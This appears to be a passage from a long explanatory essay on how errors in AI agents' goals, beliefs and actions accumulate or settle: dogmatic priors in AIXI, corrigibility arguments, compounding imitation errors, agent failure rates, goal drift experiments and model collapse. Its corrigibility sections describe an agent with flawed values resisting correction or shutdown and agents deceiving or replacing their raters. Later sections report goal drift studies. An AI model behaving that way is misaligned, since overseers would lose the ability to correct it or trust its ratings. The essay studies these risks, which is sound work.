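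If everyone keeps getting private hints, long-run beliefs again vary smoothly with the size of the error, although very weak hints leave them almost as wrong as before. It also helps if the quality can take only finitely many values. A small enough misperception then does no harm, but the largest harmless misperception shrinks towards zero as the number of possible values grows.

### An agent that never tries anything else

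Beliefs can also stay wrong when the truth is among the agent's hypotheses, because the agent never takes actions that would reveal it. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, considers every computable environment and chooses the best actions given its beliefs. It learns to predict the results of actions it takes, but not necessarily of actions it doesn't take. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how badly AIXI can perform as a result.

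A "dogmatic prior" is a set of starting probabilities that gives great weight to one environment. That environment behaves normally as long as the agent follows a certain routine, but gives a reward of 0 forever if the agent ever departs from it. While the agent follows the routine, the hypothesis that it is in this environment makes the same predictions as the ordinary hypotheses, so no observation changes their relative probabilities.

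When their parameter ε is 0.01, the agent gives the dogmatic environment a probability of 99%, so a departure from the routine can be worth at most 0.99% of the maximum value. The agent therefore sticks to any routine it expects to earn more than 1% of the maximum, and it could lose nearly 99% of the maximum at every step for as long as it runs. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), gives the example of a slot machine on which AIXI can get stuck pulling any arm that pays something on average.

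The remedy is to make the agent explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends adding a method such as Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one hypothesis at random, weighted by the probability it assigns to each, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. The dogmatic agent would draw an ordinary hypothesis about once in 100 draws and might then try something new. The first reward above 0 would disprove the dogmatic hypothesis for good. But exploration is dangerous where the ruin is real, as with the risky valve setting. An agent that controls its own program may also turn exploration off.

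### Why correcting values takes people

Observations don't contradict a utility function, so people have to correct errors in it, and an agent's present values determine how it responds to correction. Suppose a caretaker notices that the program runs the boiler too hard and wants to install the right scores. By the program's current scores, its current plan is worth 100 and the plan it would follow after the correction is worth 98. It would lose 2 by accepting the correction, so it will block the correction if it can do so and lose less than 2. If the scores were a tenth as wrong, it might lose only 0.2 by accepting, but it would still have a reason to resist.

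The earlier argument for goal preservation implies that if people give an agent the wrong goal, the agent has an incentive to resist their attempts to correct it. This problem led Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong in 2015 to consider changes to an agent that would remove that incentive.

Training an agent on people's ratings doesn't remove the difficulty. MIRI's essay points out that an agent can get a high rating by doing what the raters want or by deceiving or replacing them, so the rating isn't a reliable measure of alignment. Raters also make systematic mistakes, and an agent that learns to predict their ratings perfectly will learn those mistakes too, because the ratings it sees will confirm them.

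### Can a roughly corrigible agent repair itself?

*Corrigibility* (Christiano, 2017) proposes a different kind of goal. An "act-based" agent tries to do what its overseer would want at the moment, including letting the overseer correct it or switch it off. An error in such an agent's values becomes an error in its beliefs about what the overseer wants. If the program wrongly predicts that the caretaker would approve of hard running, her objection contradicts the prediction.

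According to Christiano, the program only has to predict that the caretaker wants the off switch to work and doesn't want to be misled, which should get easier as its predictions improve. It doesn't need an accurate picture of everything she wants. By contrast, if an agent cooperates only because it shares her long-term goals, even a slight difference in those goals could turn the two into adversaries.

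The argument also applies to successors. An ordinary agent with slightly distorted values prefers successors that share the distortion, so the error persists and may grow. A corrigible agent instead prefers successors that share the overseer's values. Even if it knows these values only roughly, it knows the overseer would want that approximation to improve. Christiano therefore compares corrigibility to a broad "basin of attraction", in which small errors shrink.

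Suppose each round of correction removes 10% of the existing error, and new mistakes add 0.001. The error then settles at 0.01, where the two effects cancel, just as a prediction error settles in a stable system. If the agent accepts correction only while its error is below 0.05, an error that starts at 0.04 still shrinks toward 0.01, but one that starts at 0.06 grows by 0.001 every round.

Christiano acknowledges that a single number oversimplifies this. Some small changes to an agent could push it out of the basin, and a learned form of corrigibility may fail in situations unlike those in training. He proposes adversarial training, which deliberately looks for such failures, as the most plausible protection.

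When value errors are turned into belief errors, correcting them depends on learning, which can fail. If the program assumes that the caretaker never makes mistakes, none of its hypotheses is true, and it may settle on whichever wrong account of her wishes best fits her behaviour. If it is nearly certain that she would hate being asked, it may never ask. It could also influence the evidence it learns from by changing what she knows or wants.

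MIRI's essay makes the more basic objection that corrigibility conflicts with planning itself. Almost any goal is harder to reach for an agent that has been switched off, so better planning gives the agent more reasons to prevent shutdown. The essay compares training for corrigibility with teaching a system that has mastered arithmetic to answer, as a special case, that 222 + 222 = 555. The lesson might hold for the training problems but fail on new ones. MIRI also tried and failed to find a formula for an agent that lets people switch it off without trying to make them do so. Christiano had answered a related worry in 2017 by arguing that corrigibility would shape how the agent reasons, rather than being a separate principle that it might reconsider once it became more intelligent.

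*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* accepts that developers and a cooperative AI can fix the errors they notice, but argues that they will soon run out of errors they can notice. It compares the developers and the AI to a shipbuilder who can test a new design only on a lake. The builder can fix the leaks and poor handling that the tests reveal, but needs a theory of storms and wear to predict whether the ship will survive an ocean storm after ten years of use.

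For an AI, the storm might come after it has helped with ten large research projects, changed parts of itself and thought hard about its own aims. The AI may be no better than its developers at predicting which of its present habits it will reject at that point. Adding examples of a bad behaviour to its training may remove the cause, or may only teach it to pass the test. If it only learns to pass the test, the 10% correction in the calculation above would apply only to visible errors, and hidden ones would keep adding up.

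The essay concludes that this route is almost certain to fail, but that estimate comes from imagining possible flaws, a method the author admits could exaggerate or understate the risk. The author also grants that each repaired flaw improves the odds somewhat. In the comments, a reader asked why the AI couldn't report a problem when it first encountered it. The author agreed that it could if the change were gradual, for example if the AI slowly came to think that it knew more than its overseer, but expected most such changes to be abrupt.

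There is little evidence to settle the dispute. Christiano describes the argument as "not at all formal". Max Harms has proposed a related design in which the agent's only goal is to empower the people in charge without manipulating them, so no other goal competes with corrigibility. Harms reported in October 2025 that essentially no empirical work had followed, including benchmarks, training runs and papers. A successful experiment would support the claim that visible errors shrink, which the critics largely accept, but it would provide less evidence about errors that appear only under conditions researchers can't yet create.

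## Do small errors build up while a language-model agent works on one long task?

A language-model agent's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, usually stay fixed after release. But its context, the text the model reads before each step, changes as the agent works. The context contains the agent's instructions, its earlier actions and their results, so an early mistake stays there and can influence every later step.

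### Imitating an expert

Language models are first trained to imitate people, by predicting the next word in texts that people wrote. Robotics researchers had already studied what happens when an imitator's own choices affect the situations it faces next. Suppose the heating program has learned by copying an experienced caretaker. In situations that arise while the caretaker is in charge, it picks a different valve setting only 1% of the time. Once the program runs the building alone, one of these mistakes may lead to a state that the caretaker never let happen. The program has seen no examples of that state, so it may choose badly there too.

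*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the loss from such mistakes can grow with the square of the task length. If the imitator errs with probability ε per step in situations the expert encounters, and the loss at each step is at most 1, its expected total loss over T steps exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. The table compares this limit with two simple cases for ε = 0.01. In the first, each mistake spoils only the step where it occurs. In the second, the first mistake spoils that step and every later one, so step t is bad with probability 1 − 0.99ᵗ, the same expression as for errors in a world model.

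| Task length | Bad steps if each mistake spoils one step | Bad steps if the first mistake spoils all the rest | Limit T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 4 |
| 100 | 1 | 37 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 901 | 1,000 (all steps) |

If an agent can't recover from its errors, doubling the length of a short task roughly quadruples the total damage. On a long task, almost every additional step is bad, so the total damage grows only in proportion to the length, but by then the agent is achieving almost nothing.

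*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an intermediate case where a learner predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. With an error rate of 1%, the learner can get about 29 of 100 items wrong when it has to rely on its own previous answers. The paper's formula matches a sequence of two symbols, where one slip makes every later answer wrong until another slip cancels it.

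Their remedy, DAgger, trains the imitator on the situations that its own mistakes produce. The imitator acts, the expert gives the right action for each state it reached, and the imitator trains again with those answers added to its data. If it then errs with probability ε in the situations it reaches itself, its extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. In the running example, the extra cost is at most 1 if u = 1, and at most 5 if u = 5.

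Linear growth therefore depends on whether the agent can recover from mistakes, as well as on how it was trained. If one wrong setting can burst the boiler, u can be as large as T, and the limit is quadratic again. A limit on uniform error has the same advantage as DAgger, because it also covers the histories that the agent's own mistakes create. Ross and Bagnell's imitator, by contrast, has a small error only on average, in the situations the expert encounters.

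Later work found both slower and much faster growth in errors. When states and actions come from a finite list, changing only the loss (the measure of error that training minimizes) can remove the penalty for longer tasks. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) credits this result to *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024).

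Simchowitz and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that when a model learns to imitate an expert's continuous actions, such as steering angles, its error can grow exponentially with the length of the task. This holds for a broad class of smooth policies, even when the expert and the environment are both stable. If the environment may be unstable, no method that learns only from watching the expert can avoid exponential growth. When the model chooses among discrete tokens, as language models do, the error grows at most polynomially.

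### Failure rates on longer tasks

These theorems describe worst cases. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested actual agents on 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning. It measured the length of each task by how long people take to complete it. An agent's 50% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original data, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes.

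*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a human. Doubling the length of a task then squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task has a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task. The hypothesis predicts that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeds 80% of the time on 19-minute tasks, fairly close to the measured 15 minutes, and 99% of the time only on tasks shorter than a minute. A constant failure rate would make sense if long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed and agents rarely repair their mistakes.

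People's success rates fell more slowly. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and still more than 20% of the time at 12 hours, where a constant rate would give 0.4%. (Ord's text gives 6.25%, which is the figure for six hours.)

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate after an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton fitted a curve with one more parameter, k. If L is the length of a task divided by the 50% horizon, the success rate is

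0.5^(Lᵏ)

The failure rate is constant when k = 1, appears to fall as the task goes on when k is below 1, and appears to rise when k is above 1. Hamilton estimated k at around 0.6 for AI agents and around 0.37 for people.

| Task length relative to the 50% horizon | Success with k = 1 | k = 0.6 (agents) | k = 0.37 (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
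| Double | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Ten times | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

The same curve can arise even if no agent becomes more reliable as it gets further into a task. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 10% risk of failure per hour and the other half a 50% risk. On average, 30% of attempts fail in the first hour. Of the attempts that survive, 24% fail in the second hour, and of those still going, 19% fail in the third. The overall failure rate falls because more of the hard tasks drop out early, even though the risk within each task stays constant. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

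Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that for both kinds of curve that researchers fit to METR's data, k = 0.6 is compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. Better measurements of the same kind can't show which of these is true.

Running each task more than once helps show whether the failure rate changes during a task. In the example, two separate attempts at a one-hour task both succeed 53% of the time, averaged over easy and hard tasks (0.9² and 0.5²). A single attempt at a two-hour task also succeeds 53% of the time, because the failure rate within each task is constant. If the two-hour tasks succeeded less often than that, the failure rate would have to rise during a task, provided that longer tasks aren't also harder from the start.

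Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found signs of a rising failure rate in the strongest models. The 95% interval for k lay entirely above 1 for all five such models in the older data release and nine of the ten in the newer one. But when the analysis included only tasks on which people had been timed, this held for three of the five and none of the ten.

In all these figures, a task counts as failed whatever the cause, so they combine errors in goals, beliefs, time preference and choice. They also depend on the condition about longer tasks, which Zhao tested separately.

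### Carrying out a plan that is already known

In the test, a model had to calculate a chain of numbers, multiplying each by one given number and adding another to get the next. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model that reasons before it answers, 24-step and 48-step versions of the same 100 chains, with the first 24 steps identical. In the pilot experiment, the model got all 24 of those steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. In one later experiment, the failure rate over steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% in the short task and 13.4% in the long one.

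A second model, gpt-oss-20b, was 31.5 percentage points less likely to get the first 48 steps right when the task had 96 steps. Longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for most of the effect in Qwen3-8B and about half in gpt-oss-20b. For Qwen3-8B, the extra numbers added only 144 tokens, far fewer than models can normally process without difficulty.

In at least some of the 48-step chains, failures were also more frequent in the second half than in the first. If the failure rate were constant, the chance of getting 48 steps right would be the square of the chance of getting 24 right. In the pilot, the share of 48-step chains that Qwen3-8B got right was about 50 percentage points lower than that. The failure rate didn't necessarily rise at every step or in most of the chains. When Zhao gave the model the correct result of step 24 and set the remaining steps as a new task, its failure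 rate fell back to the level of a short task. Such a reset needs a verified intermediate result, because restarting from a wrong one would carry the error over.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) found another reason why accuracy falls. The researchers gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The experiment supplied the plan and all the facts, so only the execution could go wrong. The researchers marked an update correct if it added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an early slip didn't automatically make later turns count as mistakes.

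Almost all the models were nearly perfect on the first turn. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, the chance of an error-free run would stay above 50% for 68 turns. But when the models could not reason before answering, that chance fell below 50% within 15 turns even for Qwen3-32B, the best model in this experiment. Accuracy per turn declined throughout the run.

To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns to vary how many of the answers attributed to the model were wrong. When the record had no errors, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more errors it contained, the worse they did. The researchers call this self-conditioning and suggest that the model continues patterns in its context, including patterns of mistakes. Larger models coped better with long contexts but were no less prone to self-conditioning.

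The error rate can level off even with self-conditioning. Suppose a model's error rate is 1% plus half the share of errors in its record. The rate then settles at 2%. If it were 1% plus 90% of that share, it would settle at 10%. Sinha and colleagues didn't fit such a rule, so their results don't establish whether accuracy stops declining or at what level.

Reasoning before each answer removed the effect in Qwen3 models, which were then equally accurate at turn 100 whatever the record contained. Deleting the earlier turns reduced the effect in models that don't reason, but asking a model to check its own answers wasn't enough. The reasoning models started each turn without their earlier reasoning in the context. Zhao's models also reasoned but had to complete the whole chain in one answer, which may be why they still did worse on longer tasks.

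Reasoning also increased the number of steps that a model could complete in a single turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 completed only a few steps, while its reasoning counterpart R1 completed more than 100. Among leading models from mid-2025, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were equally likely at every step, these figures would imply error rates of about 0.01%, 0.05% and 0.2% per step. Tiny differences in accuracy per step can therefore determine whether a model can finish a task.

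Both experiments measure errors in a model's choices, specifically errors of competence. Keeping a running total gives a model no incentive to answer incorrectly.

### Drifting away from an assigned goal

Agents can also gradually stop following their instructions, which researchers call goal drift. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the context) gave each model the goal of either maximizing profit or minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The available stocks served one goal or the other. Over 30 trading quarters, the agent then received news articles and stakeholder emails with arguments for the opposite goal, but no orders to adopt it.

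The drift score compares each run with one that had no such pressure. If an agent puts 80% of its budget into the right stocks without pressure and 60% with it, the score is 0.2. Final scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the system prompt simply stated that the goal was profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions. A more emphatic prompt, with an instruction to ignore the other goal completely, nearly eliminated the drift.

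It didn't eliminate drift when the agent had to change course. In another version, the prompt told the agent to pursue profit temporarily and then return to reducing emissions. The longer the temporary phase lasted, the more the models drifted afterwards. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after a temporary phase of 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens. It did sometimes fail to sell a few of the old ones.

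Arike and colleagues tested whether context length caused the drift by replacing the temporary phase with meaningless filler of the same length. Most of the drift disappeared. When they instead kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's actions with nonsense, the models tended to keep producing nonsense, especially after longer phases. This resembles self-conditioning, because the agent continues the pattern of its past behaviour. The researchers consider the evidence only suggestive, since most of the correlations behind it weren't statistically significant.

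Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with models from 2025. Apart from minor fluctuations, all the newer models kept to their goal for 30 quarters under pressure, while GPT-4o mini drifted as before. The researchers then let the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. When the takeover followed a temporary phase of 32 quarters, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered completely within ten quarters.

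An agent that keeps to its goal when it starts from scratch may thus fail to return to that goal once the work has drifted from it. This matters when a strong model continues a weaker model's work, or its own work after a series of errors. Similarly, when Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the system prompt partway through a run, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept following the old goal, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually switched to the new one.

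It is often unclear whether such an agent has a different goal or is just failing at the one it has. The scores measure only what it buys and holds. At least four explanations could produce the same score:

- The agent has come to favour the other goal, which would be an error in values.
- It believes that the stakeholders' emails have changed what its employer wants, which would be an error in beliefs.
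- It knows what to do and doesn't manage to do it, which would be an error in choice.
- The prompt was ambiguous. GPT-5 mini recovered fully only when the prompt stated explicitly that the budget included stocks already held.

At the end of each run, Arike and colleagues asked the model what its goal was. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named a wrong goal, while GPT-4o mini named one in a large majority of runs. This suggests that clumsiness doesn't fully explain GPT-4o mini's behavior, although a model's answer may itself continue the pattern in its context.

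The results for the newer models suggest the opposite. Several of them named the right goal after the takeover and put new money into the right stocks, but still didn't sell the wrong ones. Menon and colleagues count this as goal drift because the prompt required the sales and the same models had recovered perfectly in other settings. But an agent that overlooked part of its task would behave the same way. A clearer test would show the same model the same portfolio in a fresh context. If it then sold the wrong stocks, its earlier failure would be due to the history rather than a lack of ability, but we still couldn't tell whether its goal had changed or it had been distracted.

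### Does drift settle?

We can't tell from either investment study what would happen over thousands of steps. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue that drift in conversation settles at a fixed level. They compared the word probabilities of several models with those of GPT-4.1, a stronger model they used as a standard for staying on task. The drift at turn t, Dₜ, is the KL divergence between a model's probabilities and GPT-4.1's.

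In one experiment, models rewrote a passage over eight turns under fixed rules, such as a formal tone and exactly three bullet points, while new messages asked for a more conversational style. In another, models played customers with a fixed goal in simulated retail and airline conversations. Divergence fluctuated from turn to turn but didn't keep rising. Dongre and colleagues described the change between turns by a straight line:

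Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + b·Dₜ + noise

If b is negative, drift tends to fall when it is above −a/b and rise when it is below it, so it should settle around that value. For LLaMA-3.1-70B, a was 15.5 and b was −1.05, which gives an equilibrium of about 14.8.

A negative b doesn't by itself show that anything pulls the model back after it drifts. If each turn's divergence were an independent random draw around a fixed average, a high value would usually be followed by a lower one, and b would be −1 without any such pull. The baseline estimates for GPT-4.1 and LLaMA-3.1-70B are both close to −1. These estimates are compatible with drift that doesn't accumulate over eight turns, but they give no reason to expect either model to recover if something did push it off course.

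One of the fits contradicts the idea of a stable level. In the formula, each turn multiplies any distance from the equilibrium by 1 + b. For LLaMA-3.1-8B with reminders, b was −2.44, so deviations would switch direction and grow by 44% every turn. This probably reflects noise more than the model's behavior, because there were so few turns to fit.

Reminders of the original goal had mixed effects. In the simulated customer conversations, two reminders lowered the average divergence by 6% to 12%, and the average rating from an AI judge rose from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4 out of 5. The estimated equilibrium fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for LLaMA-3.1-8B but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for LLaMA-3.1-70B, which contradicts the paper's summary that the shift was consistently downward.

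The measure also can't separate the four kinds of error. A model may diverge from GPT-4.1 because it forgot the task, follows the user's latest request or phrases things differently. The experiments therefore show that drift need not grow within a short conversation, but they don't show that an agent's goals settle during a long task.

### Consistent and inconsistent failures

Another way to investigate what lies behind a failure is to repeat the same task many times. An agent that competently pursues a wrong goal should tend to fail in the same way each time, while an unreliable one should fail in different ways. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this idea to split a model's error into two parts:

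error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one, and variance measures how much its results differ from one another. Suppose the right valve setting is 10. A model that always chooses 12 has a squared bias of 4 and no variance. A model that chooses 8 half the time and 12 the other half has no bias and a variance of 4. A model that chooses 10 or 14 equally often has a squared bias of 4 and a variance of 4. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence", which is 0% for the first model, 100% for the second and 50% for the third.

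Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance, meaning inconsistency between attempts. Long tasks also tend to be harder, so the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were less consistent but about as accurate on average.

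Larger models weren't reliably more consistent. As models grew, variance made up a smaller share of their errors on easy questions but the same or a larger share on the hardest ones (this second trend was noisy). Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. As the networks acted on their own predictions, variance made up a growing share of their error. In the smaller networks, this share levelled off once they could no longer follow the right path and got stuck. Making the networks larger reduced bias faster than variance, which suggests that they learned what to aim for sooner than how to pursue it reliably over many steps.

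Error-incoherence is a share of the total error, so it can rise while the total falls, and it can't alone show whether long tasks do more harm. It also doesn't measure goals directly. An agent that clumsily pursues a fixed but wrong goal would also produce varied results, while one persistent false belief would make an agent with the right goal fail consistently.

The distinction between bias and variance still matters for choosing a remedy. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini, the variance shrank in proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. A single agent in the middle of a long task can rarely use this method, because it can't take an action several times and average the results. Unless something corrects them, the effects of its random errors remain and add to those of later ones.

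Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal. Their tasks favour this conclusion, because tests or answer keys defined success and they judged that training hadn't aimed the models at anything meaningfully different. If developers train a model on a flawed objective, the researchers instead expect random errors to shrink as models improve, so that most of the remaining error comes from the objective.

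## Do errors build up when AI systems train or rewrite their successors?

An agent's context usually disappears when its task ends, along with most of its mistakes. Mistakes last longer if the agent changes a model's weights, the code and tools around the model, or the notes it keeps in memory. These changes are the practical counterpart of self-modification, because the next system starts with them.

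### How much of this work AI does

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimates that Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from about 1% early in the year. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026) reports that AI collaborated with people on more than 90% of the research work, but none of it was fully autonomous.

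Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that people still contribute, mainly by choosing problems and deciding which results to trust. In one project on using a weak model to supervise a stronger one, Claude agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers had closed 23% in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Claude also reviews proposed changes to Anthropic's code. In a retrospective test, its reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

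METR examined Anthropic's progress with access to internal information. Its main estimate, as summarised by Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), is that capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research work probably accounts for most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

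So Claude does much of the work on its successors but, unlike the agent in Theorem 7, doesn't choose them alone. Anthropic also considers a future in which Claude would choose its successors alone. The Decoder quotes the company's warning that rare cases of misalignment could then compound, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them."

### Constant steps and shrinking steps

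The clearest mathematical example of errors building up over generations is model collapse, the decline of models that train on the output of earlier models. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, found that rare events in the original data disappear from the models' output, which becomes much narrower. In their experiments, each model trained on a fixed amount of data generated by its predecessor.

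The effect already appears when a program estimates a single number. Suppose a heating program estimates the average outdoor temperature in January from T real readings. Its estimate, w₁, misses the true average by a random error e₁. Call the average squared error c. The program then generates T artificial readings that vary around w₁ as real readings vary around the true average, and its successor estimates the average from those. The successor inherits e₁ and adds a new random error, e₂, of the same typical size. If every generation discards the old readings, the error of generation n is

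e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ

The errors are independent, so their average squares add up to nc. Each generation adds the same amount, and the total has no limit.

Now suppose each successor keeps all earlier readings, including the real ones. The n−1 old batches have an average of wₙ₋₁, because that is how the last program calculated its estimate. The new batch has an average of wₙ₋₁ + eₙ. The new estimate is therefore

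wₙ = ((n−1)·wₙ₋₁ + wₙ₋₁ + eₙ)/n = wₙ₋₁ + eₙ/n

The new error counts for only 1/n, and its square for 1/n². The average squared error is then

c(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

which never exceeds c·π²/6, or about 1.64c, however many generations follow.

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) proved the same contrast for linear regression, which predicts a quantity from a weighted sum of d inputs. In this case, c is σ²d/(T−d−1), where σ² is the noise variance and T is the number of examples per generation. Dohmatob and colleagues had already derived the result for discarded data. The table also includes an intermediate case, in which the nth generation discards the old data but trains on n times as much new data, which is as many examples as if it had kept everything.

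| Generation | Squared error if new data replace old | If all data accumulate | If new data replace old but the amount grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c | c | c |
| 10 | 10c | 1.55c | 2.9c |
| 100 | 100c | 1.63c | 5.2c |
| 1,000 | 1,000c | 1.64c | 7.5c |

In the last column, each generation adds c/n. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows very slowly but has no upper limit, so more data alone isn't enough to keep the error bounded.

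Even when the error stays bounded, adding artificial data can make an estimate worse. The squared error is c with one batch of real readings and rises to 1.63c when 99 artificial batches are added. With 100 real batches, it would be 0.01c.

The calculation also assumes that new errors are as likely to be too high as too low. Suppose each batch of artificial readings is instead 0.01 degrees too warm on average. If each generation discards the old data, the estimate is about 10 degrees too high after 1,000 generations. If the data accumulate, the bias is 0.01 × (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000), or about 0.065 degrees. This bias is far smaller, but it still grows without limit over further generations, whereas the effect of random errors stays bounded when data accumulate.

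### What happens in larger models

Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained series of small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories. When each model's stories replaced the previous data, the models got steadily worse at predicting the original kind of story. When the stories were added to the previous data, performance stayed the same or improved. When the stories replaced the previous data but each new set was larger, performance declined more slowly, as in the intermediate case above.

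Two other kinds of model gave less uniform results. A model of molecular structures performed about equally well over eight generations when data accumulated. When data was replaced, most of its decline came in the first generation trained on artificial examples. A model of human faces got worse even with accumulating data, though much more slowly than with replaced data. It still drew faces that differed in major features but stopped producing details such as glasses.

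One possible reason is that errors have sources besides sampling noise. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) also lists errors from imperfect training and from networks that can't represent the data exactly. These errors may push every generation in the same direction, as the warm bias does in the temperature example.

Later theory identifies when accumulating data prevents collapse. *When Models Don't Collapse* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2025) studies maximum likelihood estimation, which picks the parameters that make the observed data most probable. Under standard assumptions, models can avoid collapse even as the real share of the data shrinks towards zero. Without some of these assumptions, collapse can come arbitrarily fast, even if the original data stay in the training set. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) studies the boundary between these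 two outcomes for models that estimate a normal distribution from a growing mix of real and artificial data, without knowing which data are real.

Adding new real data also limits the error. If each batch in the temperature example replaces the last but contains 10% new real readings, only 90% of the old error carries over each round, and the squared error levels off at c/(1 − 0.9²), or about 5.3c. More complex models may need a larger share of real data. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), 10% was too small a share to stop the generated distribution from drifting ever further from the true one.

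*From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) finds that without fresh data from the real source, estimates of the probabilities of a fixed list of outcomes only get worse over the generations. With some fresh data and rapidly growing samples, repeated training can reduce the error below its starting level, even as real data makes up a shrinking share of the samples.

Researchers still disagree about whether accumulation prevents collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites work arguing that accumulation only delays collapse, and *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% artificial data can stop a model from improving. Part of the disagreement is over the definition of collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the term for error that grows without limit, while the proof concerns a model that stops benefiting from more data. The accumulating program in the table keeps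 its error bounded but stops benefiting from more data.

### Traits that pass from one model to the next

These results are about how well a model reproduces its data. There is much less evidence on whether a model's values and conduct also change over generations.

Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that models can pass on traits through seemingly unrelated data. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they instructed a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats, then had it continue sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers sometimes acquired the liking for cats. The effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters.

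The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves computation by adjusting only a small set of added weights. It focuses on models with public weights because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. That also makes it hard to know whether the same explanation applies to the GPT models.

A trait passed from teacher to student builds up over generations only if something strengthens it at each step. If each student picked up half of its teacher's preference, only about 3% of the original would be left after five generations.

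### Safety training that wears away

*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) reports a case in which errors build up. In self-distillation, one model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher sees an extra cue, and training adjusts the student to give the same answers without it. The adjusted model then becomes the teacher for the next step.

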